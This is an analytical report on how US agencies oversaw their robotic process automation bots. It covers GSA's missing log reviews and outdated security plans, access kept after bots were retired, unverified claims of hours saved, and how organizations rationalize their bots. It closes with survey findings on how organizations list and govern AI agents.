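The sample was not random, but it covered most of the relevant systems. Even if all five plans that the auditors did not read mentioned bots, a third of the 21 plans would still have omitted them.

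GSA OIG found that none of the plans complied, but some may have needed fewer updates than the auditors assumed. According to the change record in GSA's policy, the agency introduced the update requirement in November 2019 and dropped it for simple bots in March 2020. GSA OIG did not say how many of the 20 bots were simple. Even for a simple bot, though, a plan fell short if it omitted data flows, which GSA's general security policy requires plans to document in full, or non-person entities, which its access policy requires them to cover.

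Nobody accepted the job of getting the security plans updated. The policy assigned it to the RPA program's managers, but their security staff said it was beyond the program's responsibilities, resources and authority. Their objection had some merit, because each system's own staff write its security plan. But those staff may not hear about a new bot unless the RPA program tells them. The chief information security officer and the program's security manager later agreed that the program should at least track whether the updates happened.

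When GSA learned during the audit that the plans were deficient, it turned the requirement into "suggested actions". The revised policy was inconsistent. It still made system owners responsible for verifying that their plans were up to date, and referred them to two parts of the policy for instructions. The first, a section on annual reviews, doesn't mention the plans. The second, the appendix of suggested actions, leaves updates to owners' judgment but also states that a plan "must" list all the bots. A system owner could reasonably have read the list as either compulsory or optional.

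### Access that outlasted the bots

At GSA, 55 of the 56 custodians of retired bots kept their access for more than 14 days, and all the developers kept theirs. Two custodians of a retired bot that had handled personal information, including social security numbers, kept their access for more than four months. Seven custodians of another bot that handled similar information kept theirs for almost ten months.

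GSA objected to the 14-day standard because its access policy requires only that someone notify the account managers within 14 days when an account is no longer needed, and sets no deadline for closing the account. GSA OIG describes the rule the same way in one passage but treats it as a deadline for removal in another, so GSA was right about the wording. The count of 55 is therefore less meaningful, since it could include custodians who lost access on the fifteenth day. But the wording doesn't excuse a delay of ten months, or the eight custodians who still had access when the auditors asked.

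GSA also argued that it reduced the risk by switching off retired bots promptly once their process owners reported that they were no longer needed. Disabling a bot prevents anyone from running it by mistake, but it doesn't protect the data if a former custodian can still log in to the system where the data is kept.

GSA could not easily have worked out who still had access. Managers said they had asked informally for access to be removed and had kept no record of the requests. For three custodians, they could not produce any document confirming that access had ended.

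In June 2023 the program introduced a process for removing custodians' access within 30 days. GSA OIG criticized the process for leaving out developers, not matching the access policy and not being part of the RPA policy. The auditors also analyzed data on the retired bots' own network accounts but did not publish how many had stayed open, so their figures cover only people who kept access to a bot.

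### GSA's defense

GSA accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations but did not entirely agree with the finding. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *GSA risks exposing systems and data due to weaknesses with RPA program*, the agency said it had deliberately adjusted its security rules as the program grew because there was no federal guidance. It also said it had avoided "any RPA-related security incidents to date".

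The claim that GSA had no guidance is too strong, although it had few precedents and a pioneer should expect to get some rules wrong. The Federal RPA Community of Practice had published advice on controls, including monitoring, while GSA's own chief financial officer chaired it. GSA staff had also developed a handbook for other agencies that recommended periodic assessments of bots' access, as ExecutiveGov reported. This guidance was not binding on GSA, but the three checks the program failed to complete were required by GSA's own policy, which was binding.

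The absence of incidents is some evidence that the bots had done no conspicuous harm. If a bot had crashed a payment system or sent social security numbers to the wrong people, somebody would probably have noticed even without monitoring. The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence that records had no small errors, or that no former custodian had looked up data without a reason, because nobody performed the checks that might have found these problems.

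GSA also disputed a warning in the report that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. The agency called this "technically impossible" because its controls prevented bots from deleting or overwriting data unless someone had specifically programmed them to. But a developer might program a bot to overwrite outdated records and define "outdated" wrongly. The auditors replied to GSA that the warning was background about RPA in general, taken from the community's guide, and not a finding about GSA.

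### When it makes sense to drop a rule

The staff may well have been right that some of the rules were unworkable. If each of the 119 bots needed a weekly log review, GSA would have had to do 6,188 reviews a year. At 20 minutes each, they would have taken about 2,060 hours, roughly one full-time job spread over many custodians who had other work. For a bot that runs once a quarter, custodians would have had nothing to check in most of those reviews. An office worker who can run a bot also can't necessarily understand its log.

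Keeping a rule that nobody follows also does harm. The owner of the accounting system may give the invoice bot access partly because the policy says a custodian reads the bot's log every week. If nobody does, the owner is relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist, and would be better off if the policy didn't mention it. Employees who see that everyone ignores one rule may also take the others less seriously.

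Dropping a rule can therefore be a sound correction, but the organization still has to deal with the risk the rule addressed. If the company with the invoice bot gives up weekly log reviews, it could instead have an analyst compare 20 entries a month with the original invoices and set up an automatic alert for duplicates. That would take less time and might find more errors. Or the company could decide that the remaining risk is small enough to accept, if someone with the authority to do so puts the decision in writing and tells the people it affects.

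GSA came closer to this in March 2020, when it documented its decision to relax the rules for simple bots while keeping the stricter process for complex ones. The change record in GSA's policy is much vaguer about the February 2023 revision. It mentions edited content, current security requirements and documentation clarified "to align to current practices", but not that the agency had dropped the weekly log reviews and cut back the other two checks. A system owner who read only the change record would have had no reason to think that anyone was watching the bots less closely.

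The checks had never taken place, so the revision made the policy a more accurate description of what GSA did. But it also removed the clearest sign that something was missing. Before February 2023, anyone who compared the policy with the program's practice would have found that custodians weren't reading the logs. Afterwards, the same comparison would have shown no violation, even though custodians still hadn't read the logs.

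GSA maintained that its updates "ensured bots operate securely initially and on an ongoing basis". GSA OIG replied that the agency had eliminated requirements when auditors pointed out that it wasn't meeting them, without comprehensively assessing which controls the program needed. The timing and the lack of a replacement for the log reviews support the auditors' account, but they don't prove that anyone meant to conceal the problem. Staff who thought the rules were unrealistic might also have taken the audit as an occasion to change them.

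### How a check comes to exist only on paper

Writing a rule is much easier than carrying it out. To carry out the weekly log reviews in GSA's policy, the program would have had to give custodians access, teach them what to look for and free up their time. Baseline monitoring needed software that the program didn't have, and updating the security plans needed authority over other people's systems. GSA OIG did not explain why the policy included rules that the program couldn't follow. One plausible reason is that strict rules make it easier to approve a new technology, and nobody has to carry them out until the bots are running.

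A missed review causes no immediate trouble, so somebody has to be responsible for checking that the reviews take place. The auditors recommended that GSA develop a way to check this. HUD had the same weakness, since nobody there noticed that its platform wasn't storing the bots' logs.

When an audit finds that practice differs from a rule, the agency can remove the difference by changing either one. Changing the rule takes an edited document and a signature. GSA repeatedly changed its requirement on security plans while the practice stayed the same. It introduced the requirement in 2019, dropped it for simple bots in 2020 and made it optional in 2023. In response to the audit, it promised to make the requirement compulsory again. Throughout this time, the security plans for at least seven systems that bots used didn't mention the bots.

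Compliance audits might lead managers to conclude that it is safer to require fewer checks. An agency that had never required weekly log reviews would have had no violation to report, even if its custodians never opened a log. GSA OIG partly avoided this problem by recommending that GSA assess whether its monitoring was well designed, as well as whether staff complied with the policy.

Most of these checks were missing from the start rather than abandoned later. Baseline monitoring and the weekly log reviews had only ever existed on paper. The auditors did not say whether staff had ever begun the annual reviews, so those may have lapsed. The RPA program had no written procedure of its own for removing people's access to retired bots and had only the agency's general access policy. The audit is therefore poor evidence that oversight weakens as bots get older, though it is better evidence that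 a large program can run for years without some of its required oversight. GSA did have other required oversight in place, including an inventory of its bots and named custodians for the attended ones.

One problem did get worse over time, because whenever GSA retired a bot without a process for removing access, more people kept access they no longer needed.

Since the audit, GSA has made more progress on the written rules than on the checks themselves. By September 30, 2025, three of the seven recommendations were no longer listed as open in GSA's *Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026). These three were to require updates to security plans when the agency approves bots, establish procedures for considering changes to those plans' security controls, and develop a process for removing access. The other four were to reassess GSA's monitoring, enforce its policy, and carry out two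 reviews of the existing security plans. All four were still open on March 31, 2026, according to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026), and the agency had moved their due date from July 2025 to August 2026. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists the same four.

Some of the delay is understandable, because reviewing the plans for 21 systems takes longer than writing a requirement to update them. GSA can also finish this kind of work. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) confirmed that the agency had carried out the corrective actions from a separate audit of the savings it claimed from bots.

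## Savings figures that were not checked

GSA also had no reliable check on how much work its bots saved. GSA's *2020 Agency Financial Report* (2020) told Congress and the public that more than 70 bots let the agency "reclaim more than 240,000 work hours every year". That equals the work of about 120 full-time employees at 2,000 hours a year each. Three years later, the agency's inspector general reported that GSA had never confirmed the savings with the people who used the bots.

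### How a forecast became a result

The Federal RPA Community of Practice advised agencies to report the "annualized capacity created" by each bot, calculated by multiplying the number of staff who do the task by the hours each spends on it per week, and then by 52. Agencies were supposed to make this estimate before they built the bot, to help them decide whether to build it. The metric therefore measures how much time people spent on a task before automation. It equals the time saved only if the bot takes over the whole task and keeps running.

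Suppose four clerks each spend ten hours a week typing invoices. On paper, the invoice bot saves 4 × 10 × 52 = 2,080 hours a year. But if the clerks together still spend seven hours a week handling invoices the bot rejects and checking the rest, the real saving is 1,716 hours, and less once the developer's repair time is subtracted.

One of GSA's estimates assumed that 50 employees each spent three hours a week on a task, 50 weeks a year:

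50 × 3 × 50 = 7,500 hours

If GSA retired such a bot after four months, it would have saved at most 2,500 hours. An agency that left the estimate in its total would overstate the savings by at least 5,000 hours in the first year and by 7,500 in every year after that.

GSA's financial report described the same 240,000 hours in two ways. In a letter near the middle, Chief Financial Officer Gerard Badorrek called them "additional annualized capacity", the playbook's term for the forecast. Near the front, the report described them as hours that GSA reclaimed every year. A month earlier, Route Fifty's *How GSA is driving RPA across government* (2020) had reported that Badorrek's team had built 65 bots that "now save 200,000 hours per year". Readers who didn't know how GSA calculated the figure would naturally have assumed that somebody had measured it.

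The agency's administrator wrote in the same report that its performance data were "complete and reliable". The outside accountants who audited GSA's financial statements did not audit Badorrek's letter. GSA gave only one number for the bots, but it was more careful about another program, in which employees looked for work to eliminate or streamline. For that program, it reported separately the 650,000 hours of possible reductions that staff had identified and the 400,000 hours it had put into effect.

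When an organization chooses projects by their forecasts, the forecasts for the chosen projects also tend to be too high, even if the forecasters are unbiased. Suppose four bots would each save 1,000 hours, and the estimates are 600, 900, 1,100 and 1,400. The estimates are right on average, but an office that can afford only two bots will pick the two with the highest estimates and expect to save 2,500 hours but save only 2,000. The playbook's scoring formula gave heavy weight to hours saved, so it would have favored bots with overestimated savings.

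### What the auditors found at GSA

In *GSA's Robotic Process Automation Program Lacks Evidence to Support Claimed Savings* (November 2023), the GSA Office of Inspector General called the claim of 240,000 hours saved "inaccurate and unreliable". The total was not even a reliable sum of GSA's own forecasts, because GSA's figures for nine of the ten bots that the auditors examined closely differed from the bots' estimates. For a bot that handled purchase cards, the figure was ten times the estimate.

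The purchase card bot was probably one that GSA had been showing to other agencies. In the presentation *GSA's Journey in RPA*, Cavallo (2021), the deputy manager of GSA's bot program, said that a credit card bot saved more than 6,000 hours. Hundreds of employees had previously spent about 25 minutes recording each purchase, and the bot cut this to less than four. If 6,000 hours was a yearly figure, a saving of 21 minutes per purchase implies about 17,000 purchases a year. Saving a tenth of those hours implies about 1,700. GSA could have found out which was closer by counting the purchases in the bot's records. The four minutes also excluded the time somebody spent entering the main details in an online form, which would reduce the saving further.

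Correcting this error would lower the total of 240,000 hours by only 5,400, or about 2 percent. The more serious problem is that a tenfold error could remain in one of the program's best-known examples, which suggests that nobody was comparing the figures with anything.

Users of a leasing bot said it saved them nothing. Such a bot may run with no failures in its log and still be useless to the people it was built for. Only the users can report this, because the log doesn't show what they would have done without the bot.

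In a survey, 80 percent of owners were satisfied with their bots, although 74 percent of the bots had avoided no cost. A bot can save time without avoiding costs, because the playbook defined avoided costs as expenses an agency no longer has, such as an old system, a contractor or office space. If a bot saves 50 employees three hours a week each, the total is almost four full-time employees' hours. But GSA can't eliminate four jobs, because each of the 50 still has other work to do. They may be grateful for the time and use it well without saving the agency any money.

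GSA's finance office used some of the time to staff a team of six bot developers, according to the Federal RPA Community of Practice. At 2,000 hours each, that accounts for about 12,000 hours a year, or 5 percent of the claimed total. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, used a more cautious term and counted the hours its bots "contributed" rather than saved, because the employees who used to do the work were still there and had moved on to more complex tasks.

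GSA also could not calculate whether the bots were worth their cost, because it did not track what it spent on each one. Cavallo's presentation included the general claim that RPA typically pays for itself within 12 months, but GSA lacked the records to test this on its own bots.

The audit shows that GSA lacked evidence for the savings it claimed. It doesn't show that the bots saved nothing, and the owners' satisfaction suggests that many of them were useful. Some bots could even have saved more than forecast, if people used them more than expected. We also can't apply the sample's error rate to the whole program, because the auditors drew the ten bots from those with the largest claims. This was a sensible way to examine a large share of the hours, but the largest claims are also the most likely to be overestimates. HUD's savings came to only 7 percent of its reported figure, but we can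 infer little about GSA from that, because GSA had far more bots and its own staff to develop them. GSA has since changed how it evaluates its bots.

### An IRS bot that employees did not have to use

In September 2020, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) published *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement*, an audit with firmer numbers because the bot it examined kept a record of its use. The bot was the IRS's first and went live in May 2019. Before the IRS awards a contract, an employee has to check several government websites to make sure the company is eligible and has the money and skills to do the work. The bot collected this information automatically.

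The IRS expected the bot to save 11,250 hours a year, at 2.5 hours per check. TIGTA compared the bot's usage records with a list of 2,774 new contracts and found that employees had used it for 1,096 of them. That works out to 2,740 hours saved, 24 percent of the forecast, worth $328,800 at $120 an hour.

Low use explains only part of the shortfall. At 2.5 hours saved per check, the forecast required 4,500 checks a year, but employees signed only 2,774 new contracts in 13 months. Using the bot for all of them would have saved 6,935 hours, so new contracts alone could not have met the forecast. The IRS may have planned to count checks on older contracts as well, since employees also used the bot for those.

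TIGTA's own figure also depends on what is counted. Employees ran the bot 2,107 times in the first year, which would save nearly 5,300 hours at 2.5 hours each, but some of these runs were for closed contracts or used invalid company numbers. TIGTA also classed 1,618 contracts as potentially checked by hand, though for 826 of them the records did not clearly link each contract to a use of the bot. If employees did use the bot for all 826, TIGTA's figure would rise to about 4,800 hours.

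All of these calculations rely on the IRS's estimate of 2.5 hours. TIGTA measured how often employees used the bot but took the time saved per use from the forecast. A usage log can replace the forecast number of uses, but someone still has to time the work to check the savings per use. TIGTA also did not independently test whether the bot was as accurate or effective as a person, although it found that the IRS had tested the bot properly before launch.

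All 224 contracting employees had received training, but managers in the procurement office made the bot optional because it was the office's first RPA project and they wanted "a grass roots acceptance". That was a reasonable way to protect morale, and employees who went on checking companies by hand at least kept their knowledge of the process. But the savings forecast assumed a level of use that the office did not require. TIGTA recommended that the IRS maximize use of the bot, and the IRS agreed to hold at least four more training sessions. The audit does not explain why so many trained employees avoided the bot. If they found it slow or didn't trust the results, more training might not help.

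The IRS also did not know what the bot cost. The agency had paid a contractor $376,450 to help develop the bot, but the money came from the IT department's general budget and did not appear in the RPA program's spending. At the first year's rate of saving, the bot would take about 14 months to save that much. The program spent another $5.1 million in the 2019 fiscal year on software, staff, contractors and other projects, and did not calculate each bot's share. A chatbot that answered employees' questions about Windows 10 appeared to have no direct cost because the department that built it absorbed the cost of its staff's time.

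In November 2018, managers told the IRS commissioner that they planned to set up a governance structure for the program. By July 2020, more than a year after the bot went live, the program still had no approved charter, management plan, operating model or roadmap, and no common platform for its bots. Part of the delay came from a pause while the IRS reviewed its IT funding. The missing documents would have defined who was responsible for what and how the agency would monitor its automations. Without them, the procurement office could decide that the bot was optional while the IRS still expected 11,250 hours from it, and no one was clearly responsible for reconciling the two.

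### Fewer questions for successful programs

Unverified savings can make a program look better governed than it is. GSA rated its own program at Level 4, the highest level in the playbook. One criterion for that level was at least 100,000 hours of annualized capacity, so more optimistic forecasts would make an agency's program appear more mature.

In *The State of Federal RPA* (2020), the Federal RPA Community of Practice scored 23 programs on a newer five-level scale, and GSA again came out at Level 4. Programs could earn up to 25 of the 100 points for the number of bots and up to 20 for annualized hours, but none for confirming the hours with users or for knowing what each bot cost. The community validated the survey answers by interviewing the program heads, who had the forecasts.

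GSA earned 15 points for its hours. Level 4 required 70 to 89 points, so without those 15 points GSA would have dropped to Level 3 unless its total was at least 85. A program could score well on the scale even if nobody knew whether its bots were still useful, although the scale did reward some things that help with oversight, such as standard design documents and security approvals.

Other agencies then had reason to copy GSA. GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *GSA’s RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption* reported that GSA's bots were averaging about 3,400 hours each, well above the goal of 2,000. The program's manager, James Gregory, credited its success to the agency's good relationship with its IT staff. An agency that followed this example would have learned how to get bots approved and built, but not how to check whether they saved any time.

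Neither audit tested whether good figures led managers to ask fewer questions, and this would be hard to prove. Outside GSA, the claim of 240,000 hours saved led to more scrutiny, because the inspector general planned the 2023 audit partly to evaluate it. But the audit's report appeared three years after the claim, and an agency can't rely on outside auditors to choose its program for review.

If an agency calculates savings from forecasts, a bot's savings stay in the total until someone removes them, even if the bot has stopped working, its users have gone back to doing the task by hand, or the office it served has closed. HUD's total, for example, still included the abandoned bot for grant letters. A manager whose program is judged by the hours it saves has little reason to look for bots to remove.

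If the agency asks users every year how much time a bot saves them, it will also discover many of the problems that missed reviews leave hidden. A user who no longer receives the output will say so, and another may report that the numbers are often wrong. If nobody answers, the bot has probably lost its owner. Checking the savings is a simple form of monitoring that requires no access to the logs.

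GSA is now reporting the hours it saves with AI. In June 2026, Deputy Administrator Michael Lynch said that the share of employees who regularly use AI had risen from about 15 to 70 percent since early 2025, which he equated to about 400,000 hours of automation. Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026) gives no method for the figure. GSA may have measured the hours, but the number of employees who use AI doesn't establish how much time they save, since some may spend the time they gain correcting what the AI produced.

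## How organizations regained control of their bots

A company that has lost track of its bots has to review them all rather than repair them one at a time, because it doesn't know which ones it has. In this review, known as rationalization, the company finds every bot and matches it to an owner and a business process. It then decides whether to keep, repair, merge, replace or retire each bot, and removes any access that nobody needs afterwards. HUD and GSA have shown how each of these steps can go wrong.

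### Finding every bot and deciding what to do with it

A company can look for bots in its RPA platform's records, its list of network accounts and its invoices for software licenses, but each source misses some. Platform records show when each bot last ran, if the platform stores them (HUD's didn't), but they omit any bot that a business unit built with another product. The account list shows unattended bots, as well as accounts left over from bots that no longer exist, but it doesn't show attended bots, which use their custodians' logins. Invoices can reveal a product the IT department didn't know about, but not how many bots it runs, and free software has no invoice. Somebody therefore has to compare all three sources and investigate any mismatches.

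The next step is to find out who needs each bot. Personnel records show whether the listed owner still works at the company, but not whether that person knows about the bot, so somebody has to ask both the owner and the people who use the output. If nobody answers, some IT departments run a "scream test", which means switching the bot off and waiting for complaints. This works well for a bot that enters invoices every night, but if a bot prepares tax forms once a year, the complaint may come ten months later. If a bot warns of duplicate payments, there may never be a complaint, because people don't notice that the warnings have stopped.

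To decide a bot's future, an organization needs to know what the bot costs and how much work it saves, but neither GSA nor HUD had reliable figures. Putting an unused bot into use is sometimes better than retiring it. HUD OIG estimated that HUD could roughly double its yearly savings, from 1,015 hours to about 2,091, by putting three finished bots into use. That estimate assumed that the bots would save as much as the offices expected, and HUD's forecasts had been poor. Replacing a bot is risky if nobody knows everything it does, as AccComp discovered when it withdrew its accounting software.

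Removing access comes last and is easy to forget because the bot has already stopped. An administrator has to close the bot's own account and remove the access that custodians and developers received because of the bot. At GSA, nobody was responsible for this. If the bot shares an account with others, the administrator has to leave the account open and work out which permissions only the retired bot needed.

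### An invented fleet of 14 bots

Suppose the company with the invoice bot has a register of 12 bots. The platform's records show ten of them, along with two bots that aren't in the register. Somebody deleted the other two registered bots a year ago, but one of their accounts is still open. An analyst checking the purchasing records finds a license for a second RPA product, which the sales team uses to run two bots on a laptop. The company therefore has 14 bots, only two more than the register lists, but the register includes two bots that no longer exist and omits four that do.

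Nine of the 14 bots have an owner who accepts responsibility and can open the log. Three of the other five listed owners have left, and two didn't know they owned a bot. The analyst asks users and finds new owners for four of these five bots. The fifth produces a report that nobody has opened since spring.

| Decision | Bots before | Bots after | Which bots | Access to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
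| Keep | 6 | 6 | Bots that work and have active users | Any held by people who have changed jobs |
| Repair | 2 | 2 | The sales team's bots, which move to the main platform | Extra permissions on the employee's login they used |
| Merge | 3 | 1 | Bots that download bank statements for three countries | Two of the three accounts |
| Replace | 1 | 0 | The invoice bot, once the company connects the mailbox to the accounting system | The bot's account |
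| Retire | 2 | 0 | The bot with the unread report, and one that updates a spreadsheet nobody uses | One account, and some permissions on an account shared with a bot the company is keeping |
| Total | 14 | 9 | | |

The company closes five accounts, including the one left over from the deleted bot. Some of the decisions have drawbacks. The merged bot needs access to bank statements in all three countries, so an intruder who took over its account could see more than before. The new connection for invoices also needs an owner, although it won't appear in the register of bots.

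The company's fleet shrank from 12 bots to nine, but this understates the change, because the company got rid of five and added two. An organization's published count can also fall without any bots being switched off. HUD's count, for example, fell from 14 bots to seven because evaluators asked who was using them.

### The COSO guidance

Rationalization gives a company a list that is correct on the day the work finishes, but keeping it correct takes routine controls. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) is the most systematic guidance on these controls. It was written for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body funded by five American accounting, finance and auditing associations. COSO publishes a widely used framework for internal control, meaning the checks that keep an organization's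 operations sound, its reports reliable and its conduct legal. The guidance groups 14 requirements for bots under the framework's five components.

| COSO component | Requirements for bots |
|---|---|
| Control environment | Employ competent developers who follow policy; have backup and recovery policies |
| Risk assessment | Check whether existing software could do the job; identify bots that matter to internal controls; keep an accurate inventory of unattended bots |
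| Control activities | Apply existing IT rules; restrict access to the bots' code; manage changes formally; restrict who can move changes into live use; configure and monitor the servers |
| Information and communication | Check whether an existing bot could do the job; set password and cybersecurity policies; manage incidents |
| Monitoring activities | Monitor and log deviations from the bots' schedules |

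Several of these requirements address failures at HUD. The inventory should record each bot's purpose, location, version and assigned responsibilities, and staff should regularly compare it with the bots actually deployed. HUD would probably have noticed the bot running in the development environment if it had done this. Eulerich and colleagues also recommend regularly checking that each automation is still worth more than doing the work by hand. Such checks might have led HUD to stop some of its expensive projects earlier. To catch errors, they recommend audit logs, regular tests of all relevant bots, and alerts when a bot runs much longer than it should.

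The guidance is most specific about who does what when a bot changes. A developer or another interested party submits a written request, a change management team evaluates it, and designated officials approve the move into live use. The people who built and tested the change should not move it into live use themselves. A central unit, such as a center of excellence, coordinates the program and enforces common standards. The advice on the inventory is vaguer, because it doesn't specify who should compare the list with the deployed bots, or how often. A company that copied this advice into its policy without naming a person and setting a schedule could easily end up with another control that nobody carries out.

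None of the 14 requirements covers retiring a bot, and the federal playbook didn't either. The inventory requirement applies only to unattended bots, so a company could meet it without listing any bot that an employee starts by hand. Eulerich and colleagues mention the loss of process knowledge as a common problem, but the recovery tests they describe check whether staff can restore a bot from a backup, not whether anyone could do its work. To test that, a company would have to add its own rule, such as having two employees process a batch of invoices by hand every quarter.

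Professionals from various organizations gave feedback on the list of requirements, so it probably reflects what experienced people consider sensible, but their feedback isn't evidence that companies lose track of fewer bots if they follow it. The guidance also assumes that an organization already has strong controls outside RPA. An organization like HUD, where two part-time employees look after the bots, would need more staff before it could carry out most of the list.

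### Building control before losing it

Some organizations set up stronger controls before they lost track of anything. In *Governing Robotic Process Automation in the Public Sector*, Güner, Han and Juell-Skielse (2026) studied a large Turkish municipality and two Swedish universities, which they call Alpha and Delta. They held 16 interviews with 15 people between 2021 and 2024, and read project documents and annual reports.

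The municipality has about 12,000 employees and serves more than five million residents. Its IT department has controlled RPA since the first trial at the end of 2019, and no project can start without the chief information officer's approval. The department follows written procedures for design, testing and changes. By the time of the study, it had automated eight processes.

This arrangement let the municipality control which bots it had, but not fix them quickly. Several bots work through the websites of national ministries, which can change without warning. A manager at the company that supplied the bots said that when a ministry redesigns a page, every process that uses it needs revision. The municipality had little expertise in building bots and depended on this supplier for repairs. It planned to form its own automation team, partly because of this dependence and partly because the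 IT staff expected that they couldn't run the program alone once it had ten robots.

Alpha, a university with 1,700 employees, took the opposite approach at first. In a pilot project that started in June 2022, any department could have a bot if its own staff built it. The university automated six processes this way. As the pilot ended, the project manager described a switch to a central competence center in the finance department. An employee who had built bots also wanted a central team, to make the best decisions for the whole university.

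Delta has only 700 employees but had automated 25 processes, three times as many as the municipality. Its finance department led the work and formed a center of excellence while introducing the bots. Under the Swedish model, a coordinator assesses which processes to automate, controllers watch the bots and handle exceptions, and a steering group oversees budgets and security. Employees called ambassadors connect the center with the departments. The universities eventually want departments to build and maintain more of their own bots under the center's rules.

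Güner and colleagues treat the two universities as one case that moved from decentralized experiments to central coordination. This fits Alpha better than Delta, which had its center from early on. Alpha was still building its center when the researchers interviewed its project manager. The Norwegian energy company made the same move earlier, creating a central team about a year after deciding against one.

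The Swedish sequence also partly conflicts with a theory that the researchers use. Borghoff and Plattfaut (2022) identified six factors that influence how organizations govern RPA, and expected inexperienced business units to need central guidance and experienced ones to need less. Alpha, however, gave its departments the most freedom when they knew the least about RPA. Another of the six factors may explain this, because programs led by business units tend to start out decentralized, and the finance department owned Alpha's project. The approach was also relatively safe, since six bots working only on internal systems could do limited damage while staff learned.

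The study shows how organizations prepare for growth rather than how they regain control, because neither university was responding to losing track of bots when it centralized. The study's interviews and project documents also can't establish whether the central teams' lists of bots were accurate.

### Repairs at GSA and HUD

GSA provides the best evidence that an organization can correct a failure of oversight. In November 2023, its inspector general found that the agency had no evidence for the savings it claimed from bots. The inspector general recommended that GSA establish a way to evaluate each bot's performance, with measures of hours saved that an auditor could check, and track what each bot cost to develop. On June 18, 2026, the inspector general's office reported that the chief financial officer's office had taken appropriate corrective action and needed to do nothing more.

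To reach this conclusion, the inspectors met the managers, examined the documents they submitted and did "limited testing" of whether staff were following the new procedures. This is better evidence than a promise from the agency or a revised policy. But the published result is two sentences long and includes no new figure for hours saved. GSA now has a method that can produce reliable numbers, but the review doesn't show how inaccurate the old total was.

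The correction matters outside GSA because other organizations had repeated GSA's numbers. In February 2023, HUD OIG cited an estimate that GSA's bots saved 430,000 hours a year as an example of what agencies could achieve with RPA. It noted that it had not tested the figure. Nine months later, GSA's inspector general rejected the agency's earlier and much smaller claim of 240,000 hours.

GSA has been slower to fix the security of its bots. Four of the seven recommendations from the 2024 audit were still open in March 2026, according to GSA, including the two most likely to show whether anyone is watching the bots.

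The difference may have more to do with the number of offices involved than with attitudes toward bots. The chief financial officer's office could fix the savings figures largely by itself, since it ran the program and collected the numbers. The security work also requires the chief information officer and the people responsible for every system the bots use. GSA has been slow to resolve other audits too. Six recommendations from a January 2020 audit, about security at child care centers in its buildings, were open at the same time.

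HUD showed less sign of fixing its problems. In December 2025, almost three years after the evaluation, HUD OIG still listed all four of its recommendations as open. HUD was supposed to plan the program, monitor the logs, regularly remove access that people no longer needed, and make sure an attended bot runs with the permissions of the employee using it. Otherwise, an employee who isn't allowed to change a record could have the bot do it.

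HUD may have made some progress even though the recommendation is open, since a recommendation can stay open when an agency has finished only part of the work or hasn't yet given its inspector general enough evidence to close it. But HUD's circumstances were unfavorable. During the evaluation, officials were discussing whether to let individual offices build their own bots with limited supervision from the information office. That would have reduced the workload of the two employees who looked after the program, but those offices had even less experience with bots.

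### What prompts a repair and whether it lasts

Outside auditors prompted the repairs at GSA, which had by then reported its savings figures for years. Managers at Alpha and the Norwegian energy company acted without an audit, but their plans for growth gave them a reason to pay for a central team. The Turkish municipality planned its own team because its bots were breaking. In each case, someone wanted more from the bots or was already suffering from their failures. A bot that does useless work without breaking creates no such pressure, which may be why the unused bots at HUD went unnoticed until evaluators found them.

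Running out of money can shrink a program without improving oversight. HUD gave up its unfinished bots when its contract ended, but it didn't correct its list of the others. Moving bots to new software is a better opportunity to improve oversight, because a company has to decide which ones are worth moving.

Public counts of a company's bots before and after a full rationalization are hard to find. GSA comes closest among the documented programs. By December 2022 it had 119 active bots and had retired 24, about one in six of those it had put into use. It retired them when process owners reported no longer needing them, not through a review of the whole fleet. The counts show that GSA could retire bots it no longer needed, but not that it had found all of them.

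There is even less evidence that repairs last. The 2026 review checked GSA's savings procedures once, soon enough that many of the people who wrote them may still have been at the agency. It will be harder to keep asking each bot's users how much time it saves them once those people have left and no auditor is expected.

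## How organizations list, own and check their AI agents

People who automate office work had definite views on how to govern AI agents before using any. For *Agentic Business Process Management* (2025), Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues interviewed 22 of them from various industries. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and were sometimes held in groups. Ten interviewees knew the term "agentic AI", and some described it as the next stage of RPA. One hoped for "significantly more than dumb botting", which works only with stable processes and exact instructions.

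They expected agents to save time, reduce errors, enforce rules automatically and handle more work without a matching increase in staff. They worried about biased output, security, job losses, unauthorized decisions, and colleagues relying on agents until their own judgment weakens. They would let an agent prepare data by itself but wanted a person to make critical decisions. One argued that an agent that replaces an employee should work under the same rules as that employee, much as the federal RPA playbook advised agencies to treat a bot's account like a new employee's. If an agent failed, they would hold the organization that deployed it ultimately responsible, along with its developers and business leaders.

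None of the 22 had practical experience with agents, so the study covers their expectations, which were often based on RPA. Most worked for large multinationals, and two of the five researchers worked for SAP, a business software company. The researchers made six recommendations, including clear business goals, defined roles for people and agents, and a fallback if an agent fails. None of the six covers listing agents or retiring those no longer needed. The federal RPA playbook recommended a list but also left out retirement.

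### Unknown agents

Much of the evidence on what organizations now do comes from four online surveys of IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit cloud security association. A different company funded each survey and helped write the questions, and all four companies sell products for controlling agents or their access.

| Sponsor | When | Respondents | One of the results |
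|---|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | September and October 2025 | 285 | 21 percent kept a real-time registry of their agents |
| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | 54 percent had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents |
| Aembit | January 2026 | 228 | 43 percent had agents that used shared service accounts |
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | 82 percent had discovered unknown agents in the past year |

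The 21 percent figure understates how many organizations list their agents. In the full Cloud Security Alliance results, another 32 percent had records that they did not keep in real time, so about half had some kind of list. A further 32 percent planned to build a registry within a year, 8 percent had none and 9 percent were unsure. Nothing in the federal guides required or recommended a real-time list of bots.

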